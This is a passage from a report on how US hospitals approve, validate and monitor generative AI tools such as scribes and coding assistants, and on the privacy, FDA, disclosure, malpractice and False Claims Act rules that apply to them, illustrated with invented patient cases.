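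Flexible standards are a good answer to the complaint that the rules are too heavy. A small hospital can reasonably give one person several roles, and relying on the vendor's tests for a standard ultrasound machine may be safer than running a local test on too few patients. But flexibility also makes the certificate less informative, because a patient or insurer cannot tell from it whether a hospital has a team of data scientists or one manager using a spreadsheet. It also doesn't give that manager time to do the work. A fee that depends partly on size should help, but no small or rural hospital seems to have announced a certificate yet, so there is no evidence that the approach works for them.

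The Joint Commission also earns money from the organisations it assesses. If it fails many applicants, others may decide not to pay for a review, which no law requires. It also wants to reach a large market. When it announced its partnership with CHAI, it spoke of spreading best practices to more than 80% of US healthcare organisations and programmes.

None of this shows that the Joint Commission has passed an organisation it should have failed. Accreditation has the same conflict of interest, but the federal government limits it by approving the accreditor and investigating complaints itself. The AI certification has no such federal check, so the main restraint is the risk to the Joint Commission's reputation if a certified hospital turns out to have ignored a dangerous tool. Grubbs and Walders did not discuss in their interview how the fee affects the programme's independence. The Joint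 Commission could answer the concern by publishing the standards, the number of applicants that fail and the most common problems that reviewers find.

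## How hospitals approve, monitor and check their AI tools

The Joint Commission lets each hospital design its own process for managing AI, so the value of its certification depends on what the hospital does between reviews. Hackensack Meridian Health, the first system to be certified, has published an outline of its process, and Advocate Health has published the questions its reviewers ask. Both are large systems, and for most other hospitals the only evidence comes from surveys, which mainly cover the testing of predictive AI.

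### From request to retirement

Suppose a finance department wants a tool that finds missing diagnoses, like the one that flagged the hip patient's low haemoglobin.

Hackensack Meridian Health requires a structured evaluation of every proposed use of AI, whether a vendor or its own staff built the tool. Reviewers consider the tool's effect on care, the risk to patients, privacy and the organisation's priorities. A steering committee, a clinical advisory group and a working group on AI and automation share this work. Each tool must also satisfy seven "governance pillars" before clinical use, the system's chief medical informatics officer told Healthcare Dive. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hackensack forms committee to guide strategic AI integration* describes an earlier version of the process as a series of "gate reviews", in which data scientists, bioethicists, physicians and lawyers asked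 whether an idea was feasible, safe and fair, and whether anyone could act on the output.

Joel Klein of Hackensack Meridian told Digital Health Insights that the process should include people with useful knowledge, but not 500 of them. That would partly meet physicians' wish to be consulted. Hackensack Meridian lists finance, legal and data science among the departments leading its programme, but no nursing or patient group, although the clinical advisory group may include nurses.

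Hackensack Meridian staff also co-wrote a method for screening vendors' products early. *An early pipeline framework for assessing vendor AI solutions* (Binkley, Bouslov and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether a product fits the organisation's strategy, whether an executive sponsors it, what value it would bring and how risky it is. The framework is meant to support return on investment, and most of these checks concern the business case.

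Advocate Health, which operates in the Southeast and Midwest, has published much more detail. *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a leader called the business owner starts by filling in a form. It covers the problem, the intended use, the expected benefits, the worst that could happen and the evidence that the tool works. For a clinical tool, the business owner must be a clinical leader. This matters for a tool that finds missing diagnoses, which could count as clinical or financial, because a finance executive may not know how a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient.

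The hospital also adds the tool to its inventory, the list from which the Joint Commission's reviewer picked a tool at Hackensack Meridian. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), recommends recording each tool's purpose, intended users and conditions of use, and the person accountable for it. The list can get long, because hospitals that used AI in 2025 reported an average of 9.4 of the 16 uses that Richwine and colleagues asked about, and one use can involve several products.

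Advocate then rates the tool's risk, starting with ten screening questions. A tool that passes all of them is low risk. About half of the tools Advocate has reviewed were low risk, including tools for back-office work and cybersecurity. The diagnosis-finding tool would fail the screen because it supports medical coding. A data scientist and the business owner would then review it in depth, and one bad answer in that review makes a tool high risk. For example, a coding tool is high risk if its output enters a patient's permanent record, or goes to an insurer, without human intervention. If a coder checked every suggestion, the tool could be moderate risk.

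Some tools that seem harmless are rated high risk. Under the in-depth questions, any tool that records people counts as high risk, which seems to include ambient scribes. Tools used in care around birth also count, so one that suggests anaemia codes on a maternity ward could be high risk even if a coder checks its suggestions. High-risk tools go to a governance committee, which can approve them, limit them to a pilot or research study, or refuse them.

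According to Joyce and colleagues, Bryan Health divides the review of AI tools among five groups by expertise: clinical care, IT and security, legal and compliance, quality, and data analytics. Each group has its own 12-question assessment. A central workgroup first decides whether a tool needs a full review, which includes all 60 questions.

Of the hospitals that use generative AI, 85% have tools from a third-party developer, so many of the answers about a tool have to come from its vendor. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest asking whether the vendor will adjust or test the tool on patients like the hospital's own. Joyce and colleagues want vendors to point out any version change that could affect safety. Wells and colleagues found that many products lack the evidence to support their use, and argue that reviewers must have the power to reject requests without proper documents. Otherwise,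 reviewers lose time hunting for information.

Ideally, local validation tests the tool on the hospital's own patients and in the workflow where staff will use it. The hospital could run the diagnosis-finding tool on past charts and have experienced coders judge each suggestion. Advocate lets reviewers skip local validation if there is strong evidence from elsewhere, or if the tool's original setting was very similar, as can happen in radiology.

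A limited launch might then cover one hospital or a few departments. Joyce and colleagues recommend that one team deploy the tool and another oversee it, with as few shared members as possible. Before the launch, the deployment team should decide what it will measure and which results would make it pause the tool.

Once a tool is in use at Advocate, its business owner must regularly confirm that staff still use it as approved, that the underlying data and workflow have not changed much, and that it delivers the expected benefits. Each time, the owner must also confirm that no new risks or regulatory concerns have come up and evaluate any particular risk identified in the original review. This lets Advocate keep track of many tools with few resources, but it relies on the word of someone who may have requested the tool. Hackensack Meridian describes its monitoring as continuous but does not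 publish error rates or the number of tools it has rejected or withdrawn.

The last step is retiring a tool, which has its own phase in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026), an industry guide to managing AI vendors. Joyce and colleagues advise planning a substitute workflow before launch so that switching off a tool does not disrupt care. A surgeon who has relied on an AI scribe for a year will need another way to write notes as soon as it is switched off. Switching off the diagnosis-finding tool would be easier, but the diagnoses it suggested would remain in patients' charts. If the hospital withdrew it for inaccuracy, staff would need its logs to find those diagnoses.

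Small hospitals may not have the staff to do all this. Wells and colleagues suggest regional partnerships to review high-risk tools. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* describes a pilot programme launched in 2024 that helps four community health centres and one community hospital choose and manage AI tools, including two AI scribes. Staff from better-resourced organisations run monthly sessions and answer questions. An independent evaluation is under way.

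### How many hospitals test tools on their own data

The national figures on local testing concern predictive AI. In 2023, 61% of hospitals that used it tested their models for accuracy on their own data and 44% tested them for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to test locally than those that used them for outpatient follow-up. Inconsistent checks for bias can lead to unequal treatment of patients, according to the University of Minnesota's summary of the same study, *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*.

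Everson and colleagues report somewhat higher figures for 2024. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 66% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, 53% had tested them for bias, and 53% monitored them after launch. Forty-seven per cent did all three and 33% did none.

Federal figures from the same survey are higher, at 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias, because they include hospitals that tested only some of their models. Another 15% did not know whether their hospital had tested for accuracy, and 21% did not know about bias. These answers are worrying because the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's technology. Hospitals also judged their own efforts, and a test for accuracy could be a careful study or a quick comparison.

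Everson and colleagues conclude that some hospitals adopt generative AI without complete safeguards. In 2024, 28% of hospitals that did none of the three checks on most of their predictive models already used generative AI in the EHR, compared with 61% of those that did one check and 40% of those that did all three. Another 40% of the hospitals that did all three planned to use it within a year. The hospitals that did the fewest checks were therefore not the most likely to be early adopters.

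There seems to be no comparable national figure for generative AI. A hospital that tests every sepsis model may never have tested its AI scribe, because the usual testing methods do not work well on text.

### Why text is harder to validate than a score

Suppose a predictive model scores 1,000 inpatients, 50 of whom develop sepsis. It flags 100 patients, including 40 of the 50, so it catches 80% of the cases and 40% of its warnings are right. An analyst can calculate both figures from hospital records every month and compare them between groups, such as older and younger patients, to look for bias. Accuracy becomes harder to measure once staff act on the warnings, because early treatment may prevent the sepsis that the model predicted.

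An AI-drafted note has no single correct version to compare it with, because two good notes about the same visit can differ in wording, length and detail. To find errors, someone has to listen to the recording or read the chart, then decide which differences matter. Wells and colleagues write that applying traditional validation standards to generative AI is "frequently not possible", and suggest expert review and user feedback instead. They also note that reviewing the output takes a lot of manual work.

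Rare errors require large samples. If a tool suggests an unsupported diagnosis in 1% of charts, the chance that a sample of n charts contains at least one such error is:

chance = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 50 charts, the chance is about 39%, and it takes about 300 charts to reach 95%. Cleveland Clinic says its coders can spend up to an hour on a complex case. At that rate, one person could take seven or eight weeks to review 300 charts, and the vendor might update the model before the review was finished.

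Some ways of checking AI tools take less staff time. Joyce and colleagues suggest a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for reporting strange output, but this catches only errors that users notice. They also mention using one AI system to check another. The Wisconsin researchers used a language model to grade nearly 8,000 notes, far more than their staff could have read. People still need to check a sample of the grades, since the model can make mistakes too.

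### How often hospitals should check

The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to first consider how close a tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performed poorly. They recommend checking tools that inform or drive clinical decisions "more often" and say hospitals can check tools that "simply help with administrative or documentation tasks" only "periodically". They do not define either interval.

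This is sensible for a tool that schedules appointments, but it fits AI scribes and diagnosis-finding tools badly, because they produce documentation that later clinicians use to decide on treatment. The guidance counts coding and revenue cycle management as health AI, so billing tools need oversight, but a hospital could reasonably put them in the group it checks least.

A careful committee could avoid this by seriously considering what could go wrong, but a busy one could just as easily see the word "documentation" and choose an annual check. Advocate's questions are better on this point because they cover where a tool's output goes. Joyce and colleagues also advise hospitals to treat "clinical-adjacent" language model tools as a meaningful risk.

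The interval between checks matters because a faulty tool affects more patients every day. For example, a software update might make the diagnosis-finding tool suggest a false diagnosis in 1% of a hospital's 2,000 monthly stays. If staff accepted half of these suggestions, ten patients a month would receive a false diagnosis. A monthly check thorough enough to find the fault would limit the total to about ten patients, while an equally thorough annual check could let it reach 120.

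### A billing suggestion that becomes part of care

In another invented version of the hip patient's stay, she arrives dehydrated. Blood tests show poor kidney function for three days before it recovers. The tool picks out the worst results and drafts a question about whether she has stage 4 chronic kidney disease, a severe form. Chronic kidney disease has to last at least three months, so the chart does not support the diagnosis. The surgeon sees the question at the end of a long day, with the alarming results quoted below it, and clicks yes.

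The diagnosis may increase the hospital's payment, which is the concern in the dispute over upcoding. The surgeon's answer also puts the diagnosis in the patient's chart. The discharge summary includes the disease, and her family doctor adds it to her list of long-term conditions. Other AI tools may then repeat it. Richwine and colleagues found that 33% of hospitals used generative AI to summarise charts for nursing handovers and 26% used it when patients moved to another care setting. A summary could easily include the diagnosis and leave out the later blood tests that contradict it.

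Three months later, a physician considers a drug to strengthen the patient's bones and prevent another fracture. Some of these drugs are unsuitable for people with severe kidney disease, so the physician decides against it. A new blood test would show that her kidneys are healthy, but the physician doesn't order one because the drug already seems to be ruled out.

The clinical documentation specialist, the surgeon or the coder could have caught the mistake by checking the dates of the tests. The insurer might also reject the diagnosis in an audit and reduce the payment, but it does not correct the hospital's chart. If the billing department accepts the loss, it may never tell the physicians why the insurer rejected the diagnosis.

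It is unclear how often this happens. The error is plausible because, in the study of prior authorisation letters described earlier, ChatGPT-5 sometimes chose too advanced a stage of kidney disease. A hospital could reduce the risk by making a clinical leader jointly responsible for the tool. It could also require billing staff to send every rejected diagnosis back to the physician who confirmed it, so that someone corrects the chart as well as the claim.

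### What human review depends on

Hospitals rely on human review to catch most of these errors. This approach assumes that reviewers have enough time and skill, form their own judgement instead of deferring to the AI, and can spot the errors from the material in front of them.

The assumption about time conflicts with the reason for buying the tools, which is to save time. A coder who reread all 100 documents behind a set of suggested codes would save little time, so much of the saving has to come from reading less. Clinicians at Providence checked drafts less as they got used to the scribe. They may have learned where the errors usually were or come to trust the drafts too much, and the time records don't show which.

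Current reviewers seem to have the skill to disagree with AI. Coders at Cleveland Clinic and clinicians at NYU rejected much of what it suggested. This is evidence that people don't accept whatever the software produces, but it does not show whether they rejected the right suggestions.

Many of these reviewers learned their work before generative AI. Garewal writes that oversight works only if the reviewer keeps the expertise to catch the model's mistakes. In the AMA survey, physicians worried much more about the skills of students and residents than about their own. They may be right, since someone who has never written a note without AI has had less practice deciding what belongs in one. The survey didn't measure skill, but a hospital could do so by having clinicians write some notes and coders code some charts without AI each year, and comparing the results over time.

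It is harder to ensure that reviewers exercise independent judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output or to stop examining it critically. Joyce and colleagues warn that this bias makes human review "not foolproof", and that language models add to the problem by sounding authoritative even when the answer is uncertain. They do not estimate how often automation bias causes reviewers to miss errors.

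A draft may also influence what the reviewer thinks about. The small models in the Dartmouth study rarely asked about symptoms, so a clinician editing one of their drafts has to notice that a question is missing. The study did not test whether clinicians who start from drafts ask fewer questions, but that would be simple to test.

The emergency nurse at Hackensack Meridian spoke of AI output as one more data point. Treating it that way is a good habit, but it is probably easier with a risk score, which clinicians read alongside the patient's other results, than with a finished note, which replaces their own first attempt.

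Many errors, such as omissions in AI scribes' drafts, are not visible in the output. Physicians in the UCLA trial caught some inaccuracies, but their reports leave out any errors they missed.

Joyce and colleagues suggest matching review to risk. For AI agents that carry out tasks on their own, a hospital might require human approval only above a set level of risk, which would let reviewers focus on the cases that need it. It could also require a second check, make users of high-risk tools prove their competence, and retrain people who misuse a tool or remove their access. Advocate labels each high-risk tool with a summary of what it does and what the review found, and requires regular education for the tool's users.

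Coding tools that show the passage behind each suggested code make false codes easier to spot, but they do not help reviewers find passages the tool missed. Hospitals could also test how well their staff review notes, rather than only checking that someone signed each one, by planting known errors in practice drafts and counting how many the staff find.

### Training and the nursing survey

Hackensack Meridian Health trains staff in the AI tools they use and in AI generally, partly so that staff can explain to patients how the tools support their care. The Joint Commission and CHAI say staff should also know where to find information about each tool and what the hospital's AI policy says.

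In Incredible Health's survey of 2,240 nurses, 24% of those with thoughtful training said they saved more than an hour a day, compared with 16% of those without. Garewal also reports that AI use among nurses nearly tripled in a year, but almost half of users saved little or no time. Only 8% said their employer had a clear AI strategy.

These figures don't support Garewal's conclusion that hospitals have a training problem more than a technology problem. About three-quarters of the trained nurses did not save an hour a day. Even if training caused the whole eight-percentage-point difference, a hospital would have to train 12 or 13 nurses for one more to save that much. This could still be a good investment, since an hour a day is a lot of a nurse's time.

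However, training may not have caused the difference. Nurses who found AI useful may have been more likely to call their training thoughtful, and nurses with poor training may not be in either group. The nurses also estimated their own savings. The 8% is the share of nurses who knew of a clear strategy, so it probably understates the share of employers that have one.

A nurse who stops checking the AI output saves more time than one who reads it carefully, so a better survey of training would test whether trained nurses catch more errors.

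### Reporting errors

Staff can report an AI error only if they realise that AI was involved. Patients and their families are often the first to notice harm but, as Joyce and colleagues point out, they rarely see the AI tools used in their care. A clinician may also blame a colleague for a mistake that came from software.

Duke Health has added an AI flag to its form for reporting safety events. When someone flags a report, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual investigation, along with the people responsible for the tool. The reviewer records the cause, the severity and the remedy, even if nobody was harmed. Complaints about usability or fairness go into a separate log. Dashboards show leaders which tools cause the most problems and where. Staff could have flagged the false kidney diagnosis only if they had known that AI suggested it, which is a good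 reason for charts to record where a diagnosis came from.

ECRI's reporting network collects confidential reports of malfunctions, invented facts and near misses from across the country, so it can find patterns that a single hospital would miss. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) also describes ECRI's survey of 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. In the previous year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

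Another 35% were unsure, although Pennic does not make clear whether they were unsure that any errors had occurred or that any had reached patients. Respondents encountered ambient scribes more often than any other tool, at 37%, about half the share of hospitals that reported using scribes in 2025. The samples differ, but some safety leaders may not know which AI tools their hospitals use.

The survey does not give an error rate, because a leader who saw one wrong output counts the same as one who saw hundreds. Voluntary reports are similarly limited, because an increase could mean more errors or more willingness to report them. The reports are most useful for showing that the same fault has appeared at several hospitals.

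To calculate a rate, someone also has to count the outputs that were right. The American College of Radiology's national data registry comes closer to doing this for certain imaging tools. It automatically collects results from participating organisations, sends each its own figures and looks for wider trends. A similar registry for scribes or coding tools would be much more expensive because people would have to read charts and listen to recordings to find the errors.

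## What hospitals are legally bound to do, and who is liable for errors

Most of the practices in hospitals' AI policies are voluntary. No federal statute requires a hospital to test an AI scribe on its own patients or to report the scribe's errors to an outside body. According to the Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI TaskForce SummaryReport and Recommendations 2026* (2026), no national policy guides the development and adoption of AI that is not a medical device. Older laws on privacy, medical records, discrimination and false billing still apply to hospitals, whether a person or a program did the work.

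### Patient privacy

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal health privacy law, has no section on generative AI. Its rules let a hospital use patients' records for treatment, payment and operations without asking each patient. This permission covers most uses of AI scribes, reply-drafting tools and coding tools. A vendor that handles records for the hospital must sign a business associate agreement, a contract that limits what the vendor may do with the records and requires it to report breaches.

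A physician who pastes a patient's details into a public chatbot usually has no such agreement with the chatbot's maker, so the disclosure probably breaks the rules. The simplest method of de-identification requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including most dates, so deleting the patient's name is not enough.

HIPAA does not protect data that a hospital has properly de-identified. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, explains that the Joint Commission's guidance still recommends protecting such data by contract, because someone might work out whose records they are. This is good advice, but a hospital does not violate HIPAA by leaving the protection out of a vendor contract.

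State law governs consent to recording, and some states, including California, require it from everyone in a confidential conversation. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When Clinical AI Causes Patient Harm* mentions proposed class actions that accuse providers of recording visits with AI scribes without consent. These are allegations, and a software company's blog is a weak source for them, but the legal risk is real because a hospital records thousands of visits in the same way.

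### Medical records and discrimination

Medicare's conditions of participation require medical records to be accurate and complete, and the person responsible for the care must authenticate each entry. The conditions do not mention AI, but an inspector who found wrong diagnoses in signed notes could cite the hospital without deciding whether software or a clinician made the errors. The hospital's board is also responsible for contractors' services, which can include those of an AI vendor.

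Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in federally funded healthcare. The AMA, which opposed the relevant part of the rule implementing it, notes that the rule requires "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. This duty covers tools that support decisions about care, so it would usually not apply to a coding tool used only for billing.

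Another federal rule requires developers of EHR software to give users certain information about the AI in it. In December 2025 the federal health technology office proposed removing much of this requirement. The change would make hospitals depend more on what they can negotiate with vendors.

### Which tools the FDA reviews

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes software for a hospital's administrative work, including claims and billing. It also excludes some software that advises clinicians, if the software meets four conditions:

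1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information about a patient or from other sources, such as guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The fourth condition is hard for generative AI to meet. A tool can show the source passage for a suggestion, but nobody can fully trace how the language model arrived at it. The exemption requires that a clinician be able to check the output, but not that the clinician have time to do so.

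The table shows how these exclusions and a California law on telling patients about AI apply to the main hospital tools. The FDA classifications listed are likely rather than certain, because each product's classification depends on what it does and what its maker claims.

| Tool | FDA device review | Notice to patients under California law |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe that only drafts the visit note | Probably exempt | No, because the note is not a message to the patient |
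| Scribe that also suggests diagnoses or treatment | Exempt only if it meets the four conditions | No, if only the clinician sees the suggestions |
| Reply draft that a clinician reads and sends | Probably exempt if the clinician can check the basis for any advice | No, because a clinician reviewed it |
| Chatbot that gives patients medical advice directly | May be a device | Yes |
| Coding, prior authorisation and appeal tools | Exempt as administrative software | No |

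The most widely used generative tools therefore mostly go without FDA review. This is reasonable for a program that fills in claim forms, but harder to defend for an AI scribe, whose mistakes can affect later treatment.

The FDA may redraw part of this line. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for views on assessing their risk, reviewing them before sale and monitoring them afterwards. The law firm Katten stresses that the paper is "not draft guidance or policy". The agency received hundreds of comments and plans to develop a policy, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

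Under the paper's approach, a device's risk would depend on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but wants the FDA to clarify that it does not apply to software outside the legal definition of a device. If the FDA agrees, an AI scribe that only writes notes could stay exempt, however strict the new policy is.

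The AHA sent the FDA its recommendations on generative AI medical devices on 19 October, the last day for comments (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that provider groups generally asked the agency to make developers responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that a tool's maker is best equipped to evaluate it.

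The AHA took a similar position in earlier letters. In December 2025, the AHA (2025) answered an FDA request about measuring AI devices in real use. It wanted the agency to focus on higher-risk devices, fit new requirements into existing rules and allow for the limited resources of rural and safety-net hospitals, according to 24x7. In March, the AHA (2026) asked Medicare's administrator for standards requiring vendors to measure their tools' performance after release and report it to users.

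*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, is urging the FDA to keep its current methods and avoid monitoring requirements that add work regardless of a product's risk. Hospitals and device makers agree that oversight should depend on a product's risk, but each would prefer the other to do most of the checking.

### Telling patients about AI

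Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, and to explain how to reach a person. The law exempts messages about appointments and bills, and any message that a licensed provider has read and reviewed.

If a nurse checks an AI-drafted answer about painkillers before sending it, the patient may never learn that software wrote it. The exemption gives hospitals a reason to keep a person in the process. But the law doesn't set a minimum for what counts as a review, so a nurse who skims 40 drafts in ten minutes could claim the exemption for all of them.

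Texas goes further in some respects. Since September 2025, practitioners there who use AI for diagnosis have had to review the records it creates and tell patients they use it. A broader Texas act, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure when a provider uses AI in relation to a patient's care, normally by the day treatment begins. Lawyers can disagree about whether this covers an AI scribe, which works in the background and does not talk to the patient. Disclosing it anyway takes little extra effort, since the clinician should already be asking for permission to record.

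The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing them. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for federal legislation to override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a hospital in California or Texas must keep following its state's rules unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

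### An allergy missing from the note

Suppose the woman with the broken hip sees her surgeon six weeks after the operation. She mentions that penicillin once gave her hives and made it hard to breathe. The scribe leaves this out of the draft. The surgeon signs the note and does not update the allergy list, which is a separate part of the EHR. Three months later another physician in the same health system treats her for a chest infection, sees no allergy in the chart and prescribes a penicillin. She has a severe reaction and spends a week in intensive care.

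To win a negligence case, a patient would have to prove duty, breach, injury and factual causation, according to NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*. The defendant must have owed her reasonable care and failed to provide it, and that failure must have harmed her.

The surgeon owed the patient reasonable care, which includes recording a dangerous allergy she had just described. The software's omission is a poor defence, since the surgeon heard her and could have corrected the draft. An opinion article in KevinMD (2026) argues that clicking "sign" is not the same as authorship. That fairly describes how people work, but a court would probably still treat the signed note as the surgeon's own.

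Causation is less certain. The second physician should have asked about allergies before prescribing, and may be partly or mainly to blame. If that physician did ask and the patient forgot to mention penicillin, the missing entry matters much more.

If the surgeon is an employee, the hospital is normally liable for the surgeon's negligence at work. If the surgeon belongs to an independent practice, the patient may have to show that the hospital itself was careless, for example in choosing the scribe, training staff or responding to complaints. If 12 clinicians had already reported missing allergies and nobody warned the others, those reports would be strong evidence against the hospital. A hospital therefore needs to act on the error reports it collects. Avoiding collecting them is hardly safer, since a patient could argue that the hospital should have been checking.

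The patient could sue the AI scribe's vendor, arguing that the scribe was defective or that the vendor failed to warn of its known tendency to omit allergies. Courts do not all treat software as a product, so she may not be able to use product liability law. The vendor would answer that it sold a drafting tool and told users to check every note. According to NSO, it is unresolved whether developers owe patients any duty when a clinician reviews the output.

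This defence worked in an Alabama wrongful death suit over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. According to Bettelheim, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. But Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. Few of these decisions seem to concern clinical software. Dinerstein, in *When A.I. Fails Patients, Who's Accountable?*, cites a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that found only a "somewhat faint" signal in the case law.

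The recording could settle what the patient said. If the vendor has deleted it under the hospital's contract, she has only her memory to set against a signed note that does not mention penicillin. Keeping recordings longer would help patients prove such errors and also protect surgeons whose patients never mentioned an allergy. But it would increase the amount of private conversation that a thief could steal.

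Contracts can also change who pays after a court has decided who was at fault. Suppose a jury awards $1 million and assigns 50% of the blame to the surgeon, 20% to the hospital and 30% to the vendor. The hospital would owe $200,000. If it had signed a clause indemnifying the vendor, it would also owe the vendor's $300,000 share, for a total of $500,000.

According to NSO, few negligent injuries become claims, and there is little evidence so far of claims involving software. But NSO also warns that one software error can affect many patients.

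### The AMA's framework and the objections to it

Pennic (2026) reports in *AMA Survey* that physicians in the AMA's survey ranked a clear liability framework as their top regulatory priority. The AMA published its proposed framework on 29 October 2026. Its announcement calls for "clear accountability", and the framework ties each party's responsibility to its authority and its ability to prevent the harm. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the framework gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. It also targets the indemnification clauses that vendors put in contracts, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

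Under this principle, the surgeon would probably be responsible for the missed allergy if a reasonable reading would have caught the omission. The vendor would be responsible for a software fault that it could have found by testing, and the hospital for ignoring reports or giving the surgeon no time to review notes. This division is sensible, but the parties would still argue about the facts. A vendor can say it could not have prevented an omission that appears only with one hospital's note template, and the hospital can reply that it can't see inside the model.

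In November the AMA went further, Bettelheim reports, calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or technology vendor requires physicians to use a product that causes a harmful error, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible.

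The AMA's best example for protecting physicians from liability is a recommendation that looks plausible but rests on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis that the physician cannot check. Making the physician pay for this error would not prevent the next one. The case for protection is much weaker with AI scribes, because their intended use includes review by the clinician. A surgeon who signs a scribe's draft without noticing a missing allergy has arguably not used the scribe as intended and might get no protection. If a law did protect the surgeon, it would remove one reason to read the draft carefully.

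In the AMA's reading, principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards would make the physician solely liable for harm from AI tools, and Jesse Ehrenfeld complained about this to Law360 on the AMA's behalf. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was surprised by the principles' emphasis on physicians and suggested that some liability should fall on developers and on hospitals that buy or introduce AI poorly.

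Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI performs, because its inner workings can make flaws hard to identify. The AMA's proposal would instead make a hospital responsible for a tool it requires its physicians to use. This seems fair where a physician cannot refuse. But a hospital could avoid the rule by calling the tool optional while giving physicians so many patients that they need it to keep up.

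The AMA's framework is a nonbinding proposal. Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, describes it as the AMA's view of how different parties should bear responsibility. Legislatures would have to enact its protections, although courts and contract negotiators could borrow from it sooner.

David Simon, a law professor quoted by Medical Economics (2025), expects AI to change the courts' standard of reasonable care gradually, "in certain subspecialties, in fits and starts". Courts could eventually find a physician negligent for not using a tool that most colleagues use. Small practices might then face a standard that only wealthy health systems can afford to meet.

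### What makes a false claim fraud

The False Claims Act makes a hospital liable if it knowingly submits a false claim to the federal government, including Medicare and Medicaid. Under the act, "knowingly" covers actual knowledge that the claim is false, as well as deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether it is true. The government does not have to prove intent to defraud. In a 2023 case involving the pharmacy company SuperValu, the Supreme Court held that whether a defendant acted knowingly depends on what it actually believed, not on what a reasonable person might have believed.

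A program cannot know anything in this legal sense, so a court would look at what the hospital's staff knew about the program. Suppose a coding tool adds stage 4 chronic kidney disease to the bills of patients whose kidneys were only briefly impaired:

- A routine audit finds the error within weeks. The hospital corrects the tool and refunds Medicare. The claims were false, but this looks like an honest mistake.
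- A documentation specialist reports that half of the kidney diagnoses fail review, and the finance department keeps billing them. The hospital now has actual knowledge of the problem, or something close to it.
- Managers cancel an audit because they fear what it will find. That is deliberate ignorance.
- The hospital bills every suggestion automatically and never checks a sample. A court might call this reckless, especially if the vendor had warned that staff should review the codes.

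The last hospital would find it hard to say that it had no warning, given how many suggestions Cleveland Clinic's coders reject.

A court awards the government triple its loss plus a penalty for each claim, which was at least about $14,000 in 2025. If false diagnoses raised the payment for 100 stays by $3,500 each, Medicare would have overpaid $350,000. Triple damages would be $1.05 million and the minimum penalties about $1.4 million, for a total of about $2.45 million, or about seven times the overpayment. A coder who sees the problem can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

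A hospital can be liable for an innocent billing error if it keeps the money. Once it has identified an overpayment from Medicare, it generally has 60 days to report and return it, with extra time for a good-faith investigation. The AHA's March letter mentions a Medicare Advantage insurer that agreed to pay about $117.6 million over allegations that it had submitted inaccurate diagnosis codes or failed to withdraw them. A hospital that discovers its coding tool is faulty has a similar duty to review past claims.

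In a passage about Medicaid in the same letter, the AHA wrote that "fraud requires intentional deception". This fits the Medicaid definition it cites, but the False Claims Act also covers recklessness, so a hospital that relied on the statement would underestimate the Act's reach. The AHA is right that many improper payments come from missing signatures and similar mistakes. It gives more useful advice on coding tools. It wants vendors to check outputs routinely against coding guidelines, show the source of each suggestion, keep the clinical evidence behind it and send uncertain cases to a person. An honest hospital could use those records to show that it took care, but investigators could also use them to find staff who accepted codes too quickly to review them, such as 300 in an hour.

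### How insurers have responded

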